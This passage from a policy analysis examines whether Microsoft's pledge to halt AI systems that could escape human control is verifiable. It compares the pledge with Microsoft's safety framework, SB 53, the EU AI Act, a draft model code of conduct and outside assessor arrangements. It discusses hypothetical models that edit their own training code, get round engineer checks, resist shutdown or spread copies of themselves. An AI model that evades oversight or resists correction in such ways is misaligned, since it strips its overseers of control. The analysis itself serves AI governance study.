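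Coordination may also be illegal. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break American antitrust law, and AI executives had suggested that a joint slowdown would need the government's consent. On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a complaint in San Francisco against four AI companies. They allege that the push for pacing is self-interested and amounts to an agreement between direct competitors to restrain the improvement of products (Constantin, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*).

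Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had declined to join the coordination proposal that week, citing liability and competition. Microsoft had not publicly accepted it either, and neither company is a defendant. On the day of the filing, Suleyman told CNBC that the industry's shift towards safety was responsible and not self-interested. He named Zuckerberg among the leaders who had come to share his view, which was odd given that Zuckerberg had just refused to join, though someone can share the concern without supporting the proposal.

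The complaint's allegations apply to some proposals more than others. An agreement to limit the pace of development is the most exposed, because it restricts what customers can buy. Suleyman's proposal is safer, since a company can tell an outside evaluator what its models can do without agreeing to slow their development, although rivals could still get into trouble for using the evaluator to share commercial secrets. The pledge is safer still because Microsoft made it alone, without agreeing anything with other companies, but for the same reason it doesn't restrain Microsoft's competitors.

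## Does it commit Microsoft to anything that can be checked?

An outsider would need answers to six questions to check whether Microsoft is keeping the pledge. Suleyman's December 2025 statements partly answer the first two and barely address the rest.

- Which systems does it cover? Those with "the potential to run away from us". He gave no size, test score or product name.
- What triggers it? The same potential. He listed three capabilities that raise the risk, but never said that any one of them would stop work.
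- What counts as proof? He told the BBC that developers should "provably" contain, secure and align their systems, but named no method. A mathematical proof covering everything a large model might do is far out of reach, and anything less needs a standard for how much evidence is enough.
- Who decides? It could be Suleyman, Nadella, the board or somebody outside the company.
- Whom would Microsoft tell? He wants companies to declare how close they are to the three capabilities, but he did not promise that Microsoft would announce a halt.
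- What follows a breach? He named no penalty. American regulators and investors can sue over misleading corporate statements, but they would struggle to show that a promise this loosely worded was false.

### A model that edits its own training code

Suppose an MAI model can improve parts of its own training code. It rewrites the program that selects training data, runs a small experiment and proposes keeping the change if the next version scores better. An engineer approves each change, and the model runs on machines with no internet connection.

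On a strict reading of "potential", the pledge applies if a later version might get round these controls. Microsoft would stop at once and wait until it had proof of safety. On a loose reading, the model has no potential to run away as long as the engineer's checks and the sealed network are working. Microsoft would continue until an escape looked imminent, perhaps letting the model change more of the code while the engineer checked less of it.

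An outsider could not tell which reading Microsoft was using. If the company stopped, the public would see no new model for a while, but a budget cut or a failed training run would look the same. If it carried on, the public would eventually see a new model, which would fit the loose reading. It would also fit the strict reading if Microsoft had found its proof or decided that this model could never run away.

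The best evidence favors the loose reading. Suleyman told Axios in November 2025 that Microsoft was pursuing self-improvement, which would be hard to do under the strict reading. But he said this a month before the pledge, and he may have meant a mild form of self-improvement. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing how much of its training code each model may change, who approves the changes, and what result would make it stop the work.

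### Microsoft's models and other companies' models

Suleyman promised that Microsoft would not "continue to develop" a dangerous system, so the pledge covers models that Microsoft itself trains, which in practice are the MAI models built under him. He spoke for Microsoft as a whole, so a model from another division should count too, although he does not run those divisions.

The pledge does not cover OpenAI's models, which Microsoft licenses until 2032 but does not develop, or other developers' models that Microsoft sells through its cloud. OpenAI manages the risks of its models under its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from Microsoft's policy of the same name. Microsoft could therefore keep the pledge while selling access to a system that its developer could not control. Suleyman's separate promise about release might prevent that, but neither he nor Husain mentioned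 other companies' models.

The pledge is hardest to apply to a model that Microsoft licenses and then retrains. Under its own framework, Microsoft tests such a model if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The pledge sets no such threshold, and a third would be a reasonable choice.

### What Microsoft had already promised in writing

In May 2024, nineteen months before the pledge, Microsoft and 15 other companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

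Microsoft made a similar promise ten months before Suleyman's pledge, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025). Under the framework, if the company finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough, it will "pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. Microsoft repeated the clause in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

However, the framework did not originally cover the risk that worried Suleyman. Microsoft tracked three capabilities: helping to make weapons of mass destruction, helping with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. It added loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), two months after the pledge, meaning a model's ability to undermine human control so that nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down once it is deployed. In its change log, Microsoft attributes the revision to new rules in the European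 Union, California and New York and does not mention the pledge.

Under the framework, Microsoft first runs general tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering, starting during training. A model with frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment and a rating for each tracked capability. Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium, but a high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards. The levels for advanced autonomy are:

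- low: a few basic tasks that would take a person less than an hour
- medium: tasks worth a few hours of human labour, with a person stepping in when something complicated goes wrong
- high: several days' worth of general work, or the vast majority of coding at an expert's level
- critical: the whole of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour

The model that edits parts of its own training code would probably be rated medium or high, because a critical rating means the model can automate the whole process. Neither rating stops development. Microsoft would pause only if it concluded that it could not reduce the risk enough, so the framework is closer to the loose reading of the pledge than to the strict one.

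Microsoft has set no risk levels for loss of control. It writes that it is still "researching approaches" to testing for the risk and deciding how much of it to accept. The pause clause still applies, but nobody outside the company can say what result would trigger a pause. OpenAI's framework has risk tiers for loss of control, so it is possible to define them. Microsoft also falls short of its Seoul commitment to set thresholds, at least for this risk.

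Microsoft had therefore already promised the action Suleyman described, though its framework, like those of its rivals, did not require proof of safety first. The pledge is stricter, but the framework covers more of the six questions. Executive officers or their delegates decide on release, and Microsoft says it will publish each model's risk classification. Its internal auditors and board oversee the process, but no outsider can enforce it.

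A written policy also lets outsiders see when a company loosens it. Microsoft used to review its framework every six months and now does so at least once a year. It also removed a line about automatically monitoring models' written reasoning. Such changes are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from its promises to pause. It would be harder to catch Microsoft loosening the pledge, because the pledge has no official text.

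### The missing rating for MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft's flagship reasoning model of June 2026, MAI-Thinking-1, is a good test of whether the framework produces anything outsiders can use. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives no risk rating and refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations.

That report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes a lot of testing against misuse. In more than 2,170 scenarios, the company's testers tried to talk versions of the model into breaking its rules, with several turns of conversation in each. They did not test the model while it was using tools, even though Microsoft had trained it to run commands on a computer. Microsoft's separate AI Red Team and outside contractors also examined cyber misuse, among other things.

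But Microsoft put structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release". It cites two studies as examples of such evaluations, and one of them, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, tested whether models could spread copies of themselves. That risk is much closer to Suleyman's worry than the risk that a user could trick a model into giving harmful advice.

Microsoft's framework may not have required it to rate MAI-Thinking-1. In the 2025 version, Microsoft promised to test any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities and any that took more than 10²⁶ operations to pre-train. Since February 2026, it has promised to test models that fall under the new frontier AI laws and models it has heavily retrained. Whether the framework covered MAI-Thinking-1 therefore depends on how much computing its training took.

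### California and the European Union

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter in use and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 34.7 billion parameters at a time, and Microsoft trained its base model on 33.55 trillion tokens:

6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (33.55 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

The two most relevant laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act, which has a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply.

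| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations for the duties below |
| Main duties for a large developer | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents to the state | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents; under the Code, give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model |
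| Enforcer | California's attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Far below the threshold | Below it, unless reinforcement learning added about 3 × 10²⁴ operations |

If reinforcement learning added less than that, MAI-Thinking-1 probably falls outside SB 53's main duties, the EU's rules for the most powerful models and Microsoft's own framework, so the missing rating breaks no promise. The AI Act's basic duties, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data, also apply to smaller general-purpose models, and the Commission can extend the stricter rules to a smaller model it considers risky. If reinforcement learning added more, Microsoft should have tested the model for signs of the tracked capabilities. An outsider would need the full computing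 figure to know which case applies.

Under SB 53, a promise to stop could have some legal force. The law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, including any commitment to pause. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading its developer's control, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. None of this applies to Microsoft until it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it might reach the frontier without doing so. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

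The European rules are closer to the pledge. Under the Code of Practice, which Microsoft signed in 2025, signatories with a model above the threshold must assess the risk of losing control and continue developing the model only if they judge its risks acceptable. That is a lower standard than proof, but a regulator can ask how Microsoft reached its judgement. Microsoft would also have to explain what it counts as acceptable, which it has not yet done for loss of control.

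Most of this paperwork goes to the AI Office and stays confidential, so the public would still have to trust the regulator. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, and a fine of 3% of Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year would be more than $8 billion. A $1 million fine is unlikely to influence a company of that size.

### Rules for models, not for the company

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published on 14 September 2026, describes how MAI models should behave. It took five to six months to develop, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if the breach would help it finish a task.

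*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) gives a fuller summary. Models must keep their reasoning visible and may not widen their own goals. Any AI agents they delegate work to must also honour shutdown instructions. Neither users nor the businesses that deploy a model can override the red lines.

Outsiders could test part of the pledge. A researcher with access to a released model could give it a long task, tell it to stop partway through and see whether it stops. But a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere, and outsiders cannot test a model that Microsoft is still developing.

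Gibson's summary includes no rule about when Microsoft itself must stop development. A model that resisted shutdown during training would break the code, but Microsoft could retrain it and continue. Microsoft could add the missing rule to its pledge by committing to halt development if a model fails a shutdown test.

The consultation lasted six weeks, so such a rule could still appear in the final text. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet training models on the code. The company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it from 2027. It appears not to have published the revised version by early December.

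### A measurable trigger

OpenAI has suggested a trigger that outsiders could measure. The Next Web reported that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

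To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability, *p*, that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Microsoft could report this number without inventing a new test, because it already judged the base model of MAI-Thinking-1 by the average negative log-likelihood, which is the quantity inside the brackets.

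Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. This would seriously weaken such a limit at Microsoft, where reinforcement learning is central to the "hill-climbing machine". Limiting the base model's perplexity would not restrict the training that taught MAI-Thinking-1 to reason.

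Perplexity also measures ability rather than control, so a low score would not show that a system could escape control. Even so, a limit of this kind would make clear what triggers the promise. People could disagree about where to set it, but a tester with enough access could check whether a model had crossed it.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

Some of Microsoft's rivals now let outsiders observe their work from inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, the kind of access Amodei had promised. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

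In November, METR used its access as an assessor to conclude that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was speeding up. An assessor with similar access at Microsoft could find out how much training code a model was writing, who was approving it and whether work had stopped.

Microsoft appears to have announced nothing comparable. It has set up an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities to study priority risks, as SecurityBrief reported, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* mentions partnerships with government institutes on evaluation. Under Microsoft's framework, internal experts decide when to bring in qualified outsiders, who sometimes test a model and sometimes only review the company's own tests. Their work can uncover faults in a particular model, but it would not show whether Microsoft had continued a project it had promised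 to stop.

On 9 November 2026 Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with nine other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six countries. The signatories agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but according to The Next Web they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Other companies could learn from an alert that a system had escaped, whereas Suleyman's pledge is meant to stop work before that happens.
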